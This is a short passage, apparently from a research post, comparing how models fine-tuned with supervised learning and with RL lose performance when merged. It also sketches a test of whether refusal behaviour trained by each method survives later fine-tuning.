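When merged using a common method, the SFT models lost an average of 19% of their performance and the GRPO models lost 7.1%. RL also changed the parameters less. In mathematics, the size of the change was 6.5 for SFT, 2.36 for SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 for RL. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to on-policy data and partly to RL's updates shrinking as the model succeeds more often. They also credit learning from bad answers, though Shenfeld and colleagues found that this made little difference to forgetting.

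This doesn't establish that skills learned through RL are harder to disrupt. Ren and colleagues merged RL models with other RL models, so each skill may have survived because the other model contributed only a small change. Merging RL models with SFT models would help separate the two explanations. The equivalent test for safety would be to train one model to refuse with SFT and another with RL until they were equally safe, then give both the same later training.
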